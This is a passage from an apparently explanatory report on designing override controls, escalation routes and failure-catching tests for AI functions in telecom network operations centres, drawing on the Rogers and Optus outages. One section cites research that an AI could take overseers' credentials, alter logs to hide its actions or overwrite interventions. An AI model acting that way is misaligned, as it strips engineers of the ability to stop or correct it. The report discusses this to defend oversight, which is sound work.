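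Rogers' management network, which engineers use to reach equipment for repairs, also ran over the core that had failed. Remote staff could not log in, and the NOC had no backup connection from another provider. Rogers had to send people to the sites to work on the routers directly. Staff also relied on the company's own mobile and internet services to talk to one another, so Rogers sent SIM cards from other operators to its remote sites.

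Without the routers' error logs, engineers could not identify the cause for about 14 hours. They had made several changes in the same maintenance window, which made it hard to decide which one to reverse. An AI function that makes 30,000 adjustments during one storm, as T-Mobile's did, could make that decision much harder. Engineers need to be able to restore an area to its state at a chosen time, and a warning should list any human changes this would also reverse.

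Engineers need out-of-band access, a control path to equipment that does not depend on the network under repair. Without it, an AI stop button on the NOC's ordinary screens would have been useless at Rogers. Xona Partners recommend a physically and logically separate management network, backup links from other providers to the NOC and other critical sites, and a second means of communication for critical staff. Rogers built the separate network and added the backup links. *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024), sent to Rogers by its regulator, the CRTC, reports that the company had confirmed implementing all measures.

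For AI functions, the out-of-band path should carry at least the stop command, the current settings of the equipment and a stored copy of the non-AI settings. It also needs a login that works when the main network is down. The AI should not have permission to change this path. If an AI function loses contact with its override control, it should stop making changes after a short, fixed time. Otherwise, it could keep changing the network while engineers are unable to stop it.

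Rogers' outage also shows how approval rules can fail. The upgrade had seven phases, and Rogers first rated its risk as high. After the earlier phases succeeded, a risk-assessment algorithm lowered the rating for the sixth phase to low, so the change skipped laboratory tests and higher-level approval. An operator that stops reviewing an AI's changes because earlier ones succeeded could make the same mistake when the AI makes a different kind of change.

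### What the override control should show

The control below is for the handover tuner and uses invented figures. Operators would have to adapt it to each function and try it with their own staff.

> **Handover tuner, north region (412 cells)**
>
> - **This will stop:** all new handover changes by the AI, including 6 waiting in the queue.
> - **This will not stop:** the AI's energy-saving function. The 38 thresholds that the AI has changed since midnight will keep their values unless you restore them.
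> - **Predicted effect:** dropped calls rise from 0.5% to about 0.7% at the evening peak, based on the last four trials.
> - **Non-AI function:** fixed thresholds. Last carried live traffic 12 days ago. 9 of the 412 cells have no stored value.
> - **Time to take effect:** about 2 minutes.
>
> Choose: stop in cell 4417-2 only / stop in the whole region / stop and restore earlier thresholds / cancel

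Engineers may assume that a button labelled "Stop AI" stops everything, so the control should list what will keep running. If it stops the AI's decisions without emptying its queue, old commands could still run and do damage. This is similar to what happened at AWS, where the program that did the damage was carrying out a plan it had picked up much earlier. A reliable method is to withdraw the AI's permission to write to the equipment, which blocks queued commands as well as new ones.

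The predicted effect of stopping the AI should come from trials or from the non-AI function running in parallel. The AI itself is a poor source, since a faulty model may also misjudge what will happen without it. If no trial exists, the control should show "unknown".

**State of the non-AI function.** A green "available" light may mean only that the software is installed. The date the function last handled live traffic and the share of the area it can cover are more informative. In the example, the engineer needs to fix the nine missing values or leave those cells at their current settings.

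Stopping the AI in one cell is easy to reverse and should need only one click. A regional stop should require a second step, such as typing the region's name, which takes a few seconds and keeps a click on the wrong row from stopping the AI across the wrong region. The control should also check that the engineer has the authority to order a stop of that size. It should not require a written reason before it acts, because the engineer can add one once service is stable.

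A "command sent" message is weak evidence that an override worked. The screen should report separately whether the equipment has accepted the non-AI settings, whether the AI has made any further changes, and whether service has improved. The first two reports should come from the equipment's own configuration records. If calls keep dropping after these records confirm that the settings were accepted and the AI has made no further changes, the AI's current actions are probably not the cause, and the engineer can look for another one.

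**Conditions for return.** Whoever stops the AI should record what must happen before it is restarted, as AWS did with its DNS automation. For the tuner, someone would have to explain the fault and replay the afternoon's data through the corrected model to check that the error doesn't recur. The model could then run for a day without control of the network, take over a few cells, and then control the whole region again. A reminder after an hour is useful because a temporary stop can otherwise last for months, but using a timer to restart the AI at that point is risky because the cause of the fault may still be there.

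### Switching off an AI that was right

An override can also do harm. After a storm takes down half the neighbouring sites, an AI may respond with antenna settings that look strange. An engineer who restores the usual settings would be configuring the network for conditions that no longer exist.

Whether to switch off depends on the chance p that the AI is faulty and on two costs. Let A be the extra dropped calls per hour from leaving a faulty AI on, and B the extra dropped calls per hour from replacing a sound one. Both are relative to the non-AI function. Switching off reduces the expected number of dropped calls if

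p × A > (1 − p) × B, or p > B / (A + B)

Suppose a region drops 200 calls an hour with a sound AI, 300 with the non-AI function and 1,200 with a faulty AI. Switching off a faulty AI then saves 900 calls an hour (A), and switching off a sound one loses 100 (B). The engineer should therefore switch off the AI once the chance of a fault exceeds 10%, without waiting for proof.

Now suppose nobody has maintained the non-AI function and it drops 700 calls an hour. A falls to 500 and B rises to 500, so the engineer should switch off the AI only if a fault is more likely than not. The evidence about the AI is the same in both cases, so the engineer also needs to know the state of the non-AI function to make this decision well.

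Non-AI functions become less reliable over time because operators add cells without entering fixed thresholds for them, hand-written rules refer to equipment that has been removed, and the people who understood the rules leave. The best protection is to use these functions regularly. An operator could run each region on them for an hour a month, at first in quiet periods and later at busier times, and correct whatever fails. During these hours the network will run somewhat less efficiently and drop a few extra calls.

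A non-AI function can also work correctly but be unable to handle the AI's workload. Reviewing T-Mobile's 30,000 adjustments by hand would take engineers 1,000 hours at two minutes each. Switching off the AI that groups alarms could send an engineer dozens of separate alerts for one power failure. In such cases, the realistic fallback does less than the AI. Engineers might restore safe fixed settings everywhere and manually adjust only the busiest sites and those serving hospitals and emergency services. The operator should choose these sites before it needs the fallback.

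After an override, the AI can keep running without controlling the network, so engineers can compare its choices with what happened. Without this comparison, every override may be logged as an AI error, and nobody will learn how often engineers switched off a function that was working.

### Protecting the override channel

A control that can stop network functions across a region is an attractive target for attackers. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) treated human oversight as an IT system and searched it for weaknesses using a standard list of six kinds of attack. Several of the researchers work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Their analysis is theoretical and does not estimate how likely any attack is.

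Some of the weaknesses apply directly to a NOC. An attacker who steals an engineer's login can issue overrides, and the log will show the engineer's name. An attacker can also flood the link between the engineers and the AI so that a stop command never arrives. Ditz and colleagues warn that the AI itself, if its tools are poorly secured, might find and use an overseer's credentials or change the logs to hide what it did. If it gained the overseers' privileges, it could overwrite their interventions.

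They recommend intrusion detection, encryption, traffic filtering, staff training and regular simulated attacks. A NOC should also give each agent its own account, with no access to engineers' passwords, the logs of its own actions or its own permissions. Separate equipment should enforce a stop, so that the stop works even if the agent does not cooperate.

Kumar points out that a forged command to fall back to a defined non-AI mode mainly deprives the network of the AI's benefits, whereas a forged command to switch models could select a poor one. An attacker might also record a genuine command and send it again later, so each command needs a time limit or a number that the equipment accepts only once. Blocking a genuine fallback command can do as much harm as forging one, which is another reason for equipment to fall back by itself after a timeout.

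This suggests making it easier to stop an AI function than to start one. One engineer with a verified login could stop it, but restarting it or loading a different model would need a second person. This rule is safe only if the non-AI function can handle the load. Where it can't, a forged network-wide stop could cause an outage, so a stop across the whole network also needs a second person.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

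The European Union's AI Act will make some of these controls a legal duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice its failures, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

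That last requirement is harder to meet for a network than for a machine that can stand still. If an AI function balances traffic, stopping it without a replacement may not leave the network in a safe state. A working non-AI function is probably the most practical way to provide a safe state.

Most AI in a NOC may fall outside this duty. Annex III of the Act lists AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure. Public telecom networks can count as such infrastructure, so whether the duty applies usually depends on whether the AI is a safety component. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect physical infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. One of its examples is fire-alarm control in a cloud computing centre. On that reading, software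 that suggests causes or tunes handovers is not a safety component.

The Act's formal definition also includes a component whose failure endangers people's health and safety. An AI function that could cut off emergency calls across a city might meet that test, even if it is normally used to save energy. Operators should therefore assess each function separately and record their reasons, especially for agents that can change the core network.

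The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to the uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure. A system that an operator buys now may well still be running then, and specifying an override control in the contract is cheaper than adding one later.

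## How problems should be escalated between AI, engineers and managers

Escalation means passing a problem from an AI to a person, or to someone with more authority, skill or time. An override helps only if the problem reaches someone who can order one. Escalation can fail even when people have read the warnings, as it did at the Australian mobile operator Optus in September 2025.

### The Optus emergency-call outage

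Optus attributed the outage to human error during a planned firewall upgrade, so this was not an AI failure. But an alert from an AI function would have gone to the same engineers and could have stopped at the same points.

Nokia, which runs network operations for Optus under contract, locked a gateway at an exchange in South Australia without first diverting its traffic. Ordinary calls soon switched to other gateways, but most calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number, did not. Only 150 of 605 emergency call attempts connected during the outage, which lasted about 14 hours. These figures come from an account of Kerry Schott's independent review for the Optus board, republished by TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society. Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure* links the outage to two deaths, while Information Age links it to four.

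The review and Optus's own timeline, which it gave to a Senate inquiry, show who received each warning on 18 September and what they did with it.

| Time | Warning | Who received it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 12:17 a.m. | Alerts about call failures, within about half an hour | Engineers at Nokia and Optus, who each opened a ticket | They discussed it in a chat, and nobody investigated further |
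| After the gateway lock | Checks showed call failures rising | Engineers confirming the change | They did not notice the rise |
| From 10:13 a.m. | Five customers reported that they could not reach Triple Zero | A call centre in Manila | Staff followed a script about immediate danger and did not pass the reports on |
| 1:15 p.m. | The South Australian ambulance service reported a problem | An Optus representative | Optus tested emergency calls and declared a major incident at 1:51 |

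TelSoc puts the ambulance service's warning at 1:31 p.m., but EFTM (2025) also reports that the ambulance service confirmed the problem to Optus at 1:17. After the first call, Optus took 36 minutes to declare a major incident and another 29 to request a rollback. Service returned 14 minutes later. About 13 of the outage's 14 hours had passed before anyone escalated a warning.

The review found it astounding that engineers blamed the early alerts on the upgrade, according to AAP. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post, objects that the review does not cover how those alerts looked at the time. This is a good objection, because planned work does set off many harmless alerts. The automated emails to Optus did not identify the failed calls as emergency calls, and an ordinary test call would probably have connected. Optus monitored emergency calls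 only as a national total, which hid the failures in individual states. Telstra, which answers Triple Zero calls, saw nothing unusual either. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that only 66 extra calls reached other networks in 14 hours.

Escalation to senior managers was also slow. The chief executive learned of the outage at 2:51 p.m., after it had ended, and heard that it had blocked ten calls. Nokia then searched the exchange's data and found no record of the failed calls, because they had never reached the part of the network that normally records them. By 7:50 p.m. engineers had counted 100 affected customers, and the final figure was 455. The call centre heard of the first death at 8:43 p.m. A manager there emailed senior staff after midnight, but they did not see the message until later that morning. The chief executive learned of the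 deaths at about 7:45 a.m., 11 hours after the first report.

Messages to the government also went to the wrong address. According to SBS News' *Optus sent triple-zero outage notification to the wrong email address, department says*, a ministerial staffer also received the notice but did not relay it to the department. Four days after the outage, Optus (2025) emailed the department to say it would add the department's address to its database.

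ACMA (2026), the telecom regulator, has since taken Optus to court, alleging that it breached two legal obligations on 1,005 occasions. The court has not yet ruled. The Department of Infrastructure's *Triple Zero service outage* (2025) lists work on disruption notices and network testing before upgrades among the government's priorities. In September 2026 the Senate inquiry called for mandatory reliability standards with civil penalties, according to Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra's hands*.

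### Three escalation routes

A NOC that uses AI needs escalation routes from the AI to an engineer, from the engineer to a specialist or manager, and from the operations team to the model's developer or vendor. The limits below are suggestions for an operator to tune and do not come from a trial.

| | AI to engineer | Engineer to specialist or manager | Operations team to developer or vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
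| Trigger | The AI wants to act outside its limits, or lacks data it needs | No confirmed cause after 15 minutes, a possible loss of emergency calls, or a decision beyond the engineer's authority | A harmful action, a fallback, or three similar errors in a week |
| Recipient | One named engineer on shift | The on-call specialist for diagnosis, the duty manager for decisions and outside notices | The operator's own model team and the vendor's on-call support |
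| Information passed | Proposed action, evidence, deadline, and what happens without an answer | Symptoms, causes ruled out, recent changes, and the decision needed | Model version, inputs, output, and the cause that engineers confirmed |
| Acknowledgement | The engineer accepts the alert by name | The recipient repeats the problem back by phone and accepts it | The vendor names the person responsible |
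| Time limit to acknowledge | 2 minutes if customers may be losing service, otherwise 15 | 5 minutes for a possible loss of emergency calls, otherwise 15 | 30 minutes if harm continues, otherwise one working day |
| If nobody answers | The alert goes to a second engineer, then the shift lead, and the AI makes no change | The call goes to the next person on the list, and the engineer may order a fallback meanwhile | The AI function stays off, and the operator calls the vendor's senior contact |

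A time limit that is too short will produce needless escalations. If eight alerts arrive an hour and each takes four minutes to handle, the queueing model used for alert load implies that a five-minute limit would expire on about 30% of alerts, and a 15-minute limit on about 9%. Alerts about a possible loss of service can have a shorter limit because they interrupt whatever the engineer is doing.

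Each escalation needs an acknowledgement timer and a second timer that runs until someone records the result of a check. An acknowledgement timer alone would not have helped at Optus, because engineers at both companies had opened tickets within about half an hour. The timer would have stopped, and everyone could have assumed that someone else was investigating. Optus could have required its engineers to place a test emergency call within 30 minutes, before they could blame the alerts on planned work. If it had, and the repair had taken as long as it did that afternoon, service would have returned at about 2:35 a.m., 12 hours earlier.

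The operator also has to decide in advance what happens when a message gets no reply. Before the upgrade, Nokia told Optus that it would lock the gateway that night, received no reply and went ahead. If nobody replies, a change that could interrupt service should be blocked. If a change is already doing harm, it is usually safer for the software to undo it when the time limit expires.

Customer reports need a separate channel to the NOC. One reliable report that emergency calls are failing justifies a test call, regardless of the call centre's script. At Optus, acting on the first caller's report would have raised the alarm three hours before the ambulance service did.

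Engineers also need to find the escalation route quickly. One of Optus's crisis manuals ran to more than 40 pages, which the review described as far too long to read in a crisis. The names, phone numbers and time limits for one AI function should fit on a single screen, and someone should call the numbers regularly to check that they still work.

### When an AI should hand a decision to a person

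An AI that asks for help with every decision saves nobody any work, but if it never asks, nobody catches its mistakes. The break-even calculation works like the one for checking a suggested cause, but uses costs instead of minutes. In this calculation, q is the chance that the AI's decision is wrong, d is the chance that a reviewer catches the error, L is the cost of a wrong decision, and c is the cost of a review, including the delay.

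When the AI acts alone, the expected loss is q × L. When a person reviews the decision, the operator pays c and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected loss is c + q × (1 − d) × L. Review is cheaper when

c + q × (1 − d) × L < q × L, which simplifies to q × d × L > c

The AI should escalate when q, the probability that its decision is wrong, is above c / (d × L), where c is the cost of a review, d is the share of errors that review catches, and L is the cost of a wrong decision. If a wrong decision costs 200 units and a review costs 10, the threshold is 10 / 200 = 5% if review catches every error. If review catches only half the errors, the threshold rises to 10 / (0.5 × 200) = 10%.

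Reviewers can also reject correct decisions. If review catches half the errors but also rejects 5% of correct decisions, at a cost of 100 units each, the threshold rises from 10% to about 14%.

The rule would have favoured a test call at Optus. Suppose an engineer was 99% sure that the alerts came from the planned work, and a test call had a 90% chance of revealing an emergency-call failure. The test would be worthwhile if missing that failure was more than about 111 times as bad as having to make the call. An outage that can lead to deaths easily meets that condition, so the engineer could have been wrong to skip the test even with good reason to think the alerts were harmless.

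**Poor confidence estimates.** An AI can apply the rule only if it has a good estimate of q, which usually comes from its own confidence. The invented model in the discussion of calibration stated 95% confidence in suggestions that were right 80% of the time. Its stated chance of error, 5%, is below the 10% threshold, so it would act alone. But the real chance of error is 20%, so a review costing 10 units would prevent an average loss of 0.2 × 0.5 × 200 = 20 units. The AI would skip worthwhile reviews, and the engineer would see no sign of this on screen.

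**Busy reviewers.** An overloaded engineer reviews decisions more slowly and catches fewer errors. If the burden of a review doubles to 20 units and the review catches only a fifth of errors, the threshold becomes 20 / (0.2 × 200) = 50%. Under the formula, the AI would then act alone on decisions almost as likely to be wrong as right, probably during a major outage. The formula assumes that the AI must either act or ask, but many changes in a NOC, such as tuning handovers or saving energy, can wait an hour, and a non-AI function can take over most of the rest. An operator should therefore cap the number of decisions waiting for one engineer. When the queue reaches the cap, the AI should postpone optional changes instead of approving them itself.

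Each escalation also delays the ones behind it, so an AI that counts only the four minutes of the engineer's time will underestimate c and escalate too often.

### Triggers other than low confidence

An AI's confidence is least useful for the most serious decisions. Suppose a wrong decision costs 20,000 units instead of 200, and review still costs 10 and catches half the errors. Review is then worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 0.1%. To show that an AI's error rate is below that threshold, an operator would need about 3,000 checked decisions with no mistakes, and few NOCs will have that many for a rare and dangerous action. It makes more sense to require a person to approve such actions, whatever the AI's confidence.

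Operators can base that requirement on other properties of the action, but each has its own weakness.

| Trigger | When it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The AI's stated confidence matches its past accuracy | The AI is confidently wrong, for example because a data feed has stopped |
| Serious consequences | The operator has marked the equipment that carries critical services | The marking is missing or wrong |
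| Hard to reverse | The type of action shows it in advance, as with restarts, deletions and software updates | Small reversible changes add up, or the change cuts the path that engineers need to undo it |
| Many customers affected | The outage is broad and the software can count its effects | The few customers affected are in danger, or failed calls leave no record |

Optus had problems with both its risk ratings and its customer count. The firewall was listed as low risk in the inventory and Nokia rated the change as having no impact, so the change did not go to senior review. The count of affected customers then started at ten and stayed wrong for hours. A rule that escalated only outages affecting at least, say, 1,000 customers would not have triggered even with the correct total of 455.

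Reversibility is probably the easiest of the four to apply, because it depends mostly on the type of action. An operator should still measure how long reversal takes. If a change takes a second to make and 40 minutes to undo, a customer who needs an ambulance in that time may be unable to call one.

A workable policy could use all four triggers in this order:

1. A person approves any AI action that could interrupt emergency calls, that engineers cannot undo within five minutes, or that could cut off more than 10,000 customers. Equipment with no risk marking counts as critical.
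2. For all other actions, the AI escalates when its measured error rate for similar decisions is above the threshold.
3. If nobody answers in time, the AI leaves the network as it is. It may still undo its own last change when the operator has approved that in advance.

The first rule will send engineers some decisions that turn out to be routine. If there are too many of these, the operator should narrow the AI's permissions or correct the risk markings. Raising the limits just to shorten the queue would let through the actions the rule is meant to catch.

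### Who may order a fallback at night

The engineer on shift should be able to order a fallback without a manager's consent. Managers are hardest to reach at night, and a mistaken fallback usually does less harm than waiting for a manager.

In the region used for the earlier handover figures, a faulty AI dropped 900 more calls an hour than the non-AI function, while replacing a sound AI led to 100 extra dropped calls an hour. If the engineer waits 20 minutes for a manager's answer while the AI is faulty, the network drops 300 extra calls. If the engineer instead switches to the non-AI function at once, and the AI turns out to be sound, the network drops about 33 extra calls before the manager reverses the decision 20 minutes later.

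A standing order could divide the authority as follows:

| Decision | Who may take it at night | When the duty manager hears |
|---|---|---|
| Fall back in one cell or site | Any engineer on shift | In the morning report |
| Fall back across a region, with a recently tested non-AI function | Any engineer on shift | Within 15 minutes |
| Fall back across the whole network, or to an untested non-AI function | Two engineers, one of whom may be on call | Immediately, in parallel |
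| Restart the AI or load another model | Two people, after someone has explained the fault | Before the restart |

Some centres have only one engineer on duty at night. If the on-call engineer doesn't answer within five minutes and customers are losing service, the engineer on duty should be allowed to fall back one region at a time, starting where the harm is worst. This limit prevents one person, or someone using a stolen login, from switching off everything at once.

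An engineer may not need to ask a manager before overriding the AI. Asking first is reasonable because the manager may know about a problem in another region, or that the non-AI function has been failing its tests. But the override screen can show most of this information directly, and the manager can still reverse the decision.

Written authority may not be enough for a person to intervene. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) list authority as only one part of this ability. The person also needs skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation, and has to coordinate with others who share the responsibility. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

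Engineers' willingness to order a fallback depends largely on how managers treated the last engineer who stopped an AI that was working properly. If a manager demands a justification at 3 a.m., engineers will probably order fewer fallbacks, including fewer necessary ones. The standing order should therefore protect anyone who orders a fallback in good faith.

Contractors need the same protection. In a CommsDay article on the review, reprinted by TelSoc, Grahame Lynch writes that Schott thought morale in the offshore operations seemed poor, which might discourage staff from challenging errors. If a contractor's engineers watch the network at night, the contract should give them authority to order a fallback themselves.

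### From the operations centre to the model's developer

An engineer can undo a bad handover threshold but usually can't repair the model that chose it. Gaube and colleagues put these jobs in separate layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, people correct or stop individual outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight, people review results over days or weeks, then retrain or redesign the AI or change how others work with it. In a third layer, compliance oversight, people enforce legal and contractual duties. If someone in the real-time layer finds a risk they can't reduce, they report it to the systemic layer.

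Suppose engineers on five different shifts each undo one of the handover tuner's changes. Each engineer sees one odd decision and fixes it. Only someone who reviews the whole week can see that all five decisions came after the update to version 5.2. The software should therefore count reversals and open a ticket for the model team at the third, so that noticing the pattern does not depend on anyone's memory.

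One person can hold several of the roles that the layers describe. In a small NOC, the same specialist might undo a change at night and review the model's record the next day. Every flag still needs one owner. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they wrote down the roles and found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the work to the other. They also applied it to air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics, but not to telecom. These exercises tested whether people could use the framework to plan oversight, so they are weaker evidence than a measured reduction in harm would be.

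The vendor needs enough information to reproduce the error. The software should save the model's inputs at the moment of each override, because new network measurements may soon overwrite them. The vendor should report whether it changed anything recently and whether other operators have seen the same problem. Engineers should never have to wait for this reply before restoring service, because finding a fault in a model can take days.

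### What to record afterwards

India has a standard for recording such incidents, which the head of the country's Telecommunication Engineering Centre presented in February 2026. Digital Watch's *AI Automation in Telecom* (2026) reports that the session's moderator called it arguably the world's first AI incident reporting standard for telecom. Its 30 key fields cover the application, technology, impact and cause, and it classifies incidents by type, affected system and severity. The standard is voluntary and includes no method for mitigating incidents, so an operator still needs its own escalation routes.

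The invented record below applies those four subjects to the handover tuner and adds a fifth for escalation.

| Subject | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Application | Handover tuner, north region, allowed to act without approval |
| Technology | Model version 5.2, newest input one minute old |
| Impact | Cell 4417-2 dropped about 3% of calls from 14:15 to 14:42; test emergency calls connected |
| Cause | The threshold change at 14:10, confirmed by restoring the old value while the extra traffic continued |
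| Escalation | Alert at 14:31, accepted at 14:33, threshold restored at 14:40, model team told at 15:05 |

The escalation entry should also record what the engineer could see at each point and why the chosen response seemed right. Surfing Complexity criticises the Schott review mainly for listing ten mistakes without explaining why they made sense to the people involved. For example, managers who read only "engineer ignored alert" may decide to retrain that engineer. Recording that the alert did not mention emergency calls, and that 40 similar alerts that month came from planned work, would give them reason to change the alert instead.

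Operators should keep shorter records of escalations in which the AI turned out to be right, because its error rate will look too high without them. They should also keep a random sample of decisions that the AI never escalated. They need this sample to estimate how often it is wrong when it acts alone, and so to get a sound value of q for the escalation threshold.

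## How to test whether operators catch AI failures

An operator can write good escalation rules and still not know whether its engineers would notice a failing AI, because on most shifts the AI makes few errors for them to catch. The most direct way to find out is to plant AI errors and count how many the engineers notice. No published trial appears to have done this with network, cloud or grid operators. The closest trials measured how fast engineers worked with an AI or how useful they found it.

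### What trials with engineers have measured

The most relevant trial took place in Alibaba Cloud's network operations centre. It tested BiAn, a tool that uses language models to rank the devices most likely to have caused an incident (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks*). For ten months, on-call engineers stayed responsible for the live network while shadow operators investigated incidents with BiAn or a simpler AI tool. Compared with fully manual investigation, BiAn cut the time to find the cause by 20.5% on average and by 55.2% in high-risk incidents.

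This test took place in a live setting and had a comparison group, which is rare. But the operators knew which tool they had, and the team had worked closely with BiAn's developers. The test also measured speed, not how often operators rejected a wrong ranking. In a separate test on 357 past incidents, BiAn ranked the wrong device first in 4.5% of all cases and in more than 10% of high-risk ones, where it saved the most time.

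In *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?*, Nakamura and Eguchi (2026) gave a chatbot to 105 engineers who were building and running a temporary network of about 700 devices for a trade show in Tokyo. The engineers rated only 389 of its 4,007 responses. Overall, 68.1% of the ratings were positive, compared with 58.7% for troubleshooting. However, an engineer who believed a wrong answer would probably have rated it helpful.

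Total repair time is also a poor measure. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* covers 232 incidents at Amazon Web Services. The AI was active throughout, but the weekly average time to resolve an alarm ticket ranged from under one day to almost 13 days. The researchers would have liked to measure time to diagnosis, because many outside factors affect total repair time.

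### From replays to live shifts

A test programme can begin with replays of past incidents, which pose no risk to the network. Engineers see the old alarms and the AI's output on a copy of their screens and diagnose the fault again. The network operator has to save the data first. Alibaba deletes operational data after set periods, and its older logs lacked the network map and order of events that BiAn's developers later wanted to add. Replays also contain few AI errors. At BiAn's error rate, 357 incidents collected over 17 months would include only about 16 wrong rankings.

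Simulator trials fill that gap because testers can plant as many errors as they need, including ones too dangerous for a live network. Power grid tools would also suit such trials. The assistant in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) recommends actions within three seconds and leaves the final choice to a person. The tool in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) offers several plans for relieving an overloaded line. A tester could put a harmful plan among them and see which operators choose it.

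Next, the AI can run on live data without authority to act, while engineers work as usual, to measure its real error rate. *Mining Root Cause Knowledge from Cloud Service Incident Investigations for AIOps* (2022) describes a pilot in which engineers found the causes of 50 incidents themselves and compared them with the AI's top ten suggestions. They found a close match for 28 incidents, ranked about third on average. An operator should hide the AI's output until the engineer has recorded a cause, and have someone else judge whether the two match. This stage can't show whether engineers rely too much on the AI, because they aren't yet using it.

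Drills on shift come last. They test engineers with ordinary staffing, interruptions and tiredness, but they carry some risk to live service.

### Planting the errors

The tests should include all five kinds of AI failure, and the testers should decide beforehand what counts as catching each one.

| Failure | What the testers plant | The engineer has caught it after |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | An outage alert for a link that engineers emptied for planned work | Closing it on the evidence of the works calendar or traffic data |
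| Miss | No alert for a splice whose light readings are getting worse | Opening an incident before the link fails |
| Wrong cause | A plausible wrong cause, supported by true but misleading evidence | Ruling it out with a check or recording a different cause |
| Harmful action | A repair that clears the reported fault but breaks another route | Reversing it and stopping the AI from repeating it |
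| Gradual loss of accuracy | Forecasts that get slightly worse in each session | Reporting the trend to the model team |

Real AI mistakes make better test material than invented ones, which may be too obvious. At the Tokyo trade show, the chatbot wrote configuration commands for the wrong router operating system and listed tickets that did not exist. However, the 14.9% of its commands that failed because of syntax errors would make poor test material, because the router itself rejects them.

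Testers can draw on *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) for harmful actions. It tested nine language models on 231 faults, and the models rarely resolved a fault completely and often introduced new ones. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (2025) comes with more than 900 public reasoning records from AI agents, which testers can search for convincing mistakes.

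Most of the AI's outputs in a test should be correct, and a few of the correct ones should look odd, such as unusual antenna settings that suit the network after a storm. Otherwise, an engineer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

Each incident also needs two versions, one where the AI output is correct and one where it is wrong. Half the engineers using AI get each version, and a separate group works without AI. If 80% of engineers find the cause without AI but only 55% do with a wrong suggestion, the 25-point difference measures the harm from the suggestion rather than the difficulty of the incident.

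Testers should plant the same kinds of error at quiet and busy times. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, worked in a simulated chemical plant in four groups, each with different support. During an alarm flood, the group with filtered alarms made significantly fewer errors than the group with unfiltered ones. In two scenarios without a flood, the groups' error rates did not differ significantly, so tests at quiet times alone would have missed the difference. However, the faults were in the plant, not in an AI, and the study compared so many measures that one or two differences could be due to chance.

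### What to measure

The testers need six measures:

- the share of planted AI failures that engineers catch;
- time to notice, from the first visible evidence of the failure to the engineer's first recorded doubt, such as opening the raw readings;
- time to safe state, from the start of the failure until the harm has stopped and the equipment confirms its restored settings or non-AI function;
- wrong overrides, the share of correct AI outputs that engineers reject;
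- the share of correct suggestions that engineers accept;
- workload.

Even a familiar measure such as response time needs a definition for each scenario. In Amazu and colleagues' study, a short response time was good in two scenarios, but in the alarm flood, "response time" meant how long participants kept the reactor under control, so longer was better.

Time to notice can also mislead when engineers miss some failures. If they notice six of ten failures after four minutes each and never notice the other four, the average is still four minutes. The average should always appear next to the share of failures caught.

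The log should record what engineers check as well as what they decide. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) classifies earlier experiments by whether they measured skepticism, verification or reliance. An engineer can doubt a suggested cause, check it against the same faulty data and then follow it. Testers who see only the final decision may wrongly conclude that the engineer never checked. Acceptance is easier to record if engineers must confirm it. In the plant simulator in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), participants acknowledge a suggestion before following it.

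A common way to measure workload is NASA-TLX, a short questionnaire that people complete straight after a task. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, usually from 0 to 100. The simplest score is the average of the six, with performance rated so that a higher number means a worse result. Testers should compare each engineer's scores with and without the AI, because people use the scales differently. A low score can be a bad sign, because engineers who have stopped checking the AI may also report a low workload.

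### Appropriate reliance in a two-by-two table

*PACE-LM* (2023), a paper on using GPT-4 to diagnose cloud incidents, describes a dilemma for engineers, who take a risk if they trust the AI blindly but lose its benefits if they ignore all its predictions. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The table below uses invented results from 200 decisions. "Follows" includes doing nothing when the AI is silent.

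| | Engineer follows | Engineer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 144 | 16 | 160 |
| AI is wrong | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

The engineers caught 28 of 40 wrong outputs (70%). They accepted 144 of 160 correct ones (90%) and wrongly overrode the other 16 (10%). Adding the first two rates and subtracting 100% gives a reliance score, here 60 points. An engineer who accepts every output or rejects every output scores zero. If engineers leave some outputs undecided, the table needs a third column for them.

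The engineers made the right decision in 172 of 200 cases (86%), compared with 80% if they had followed every output. This comparison depends on how many errors the testers plant. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time, the same engineers would be right in 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 89% of cases, below the 95% they would reach by always agreeing. Their review could still be worthwhile, because one harmful action may do far more harm than several wrong overrides. But the operator would need to reduce wrong overrides as well as missed errors.

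### Why the override rate is ambiguous

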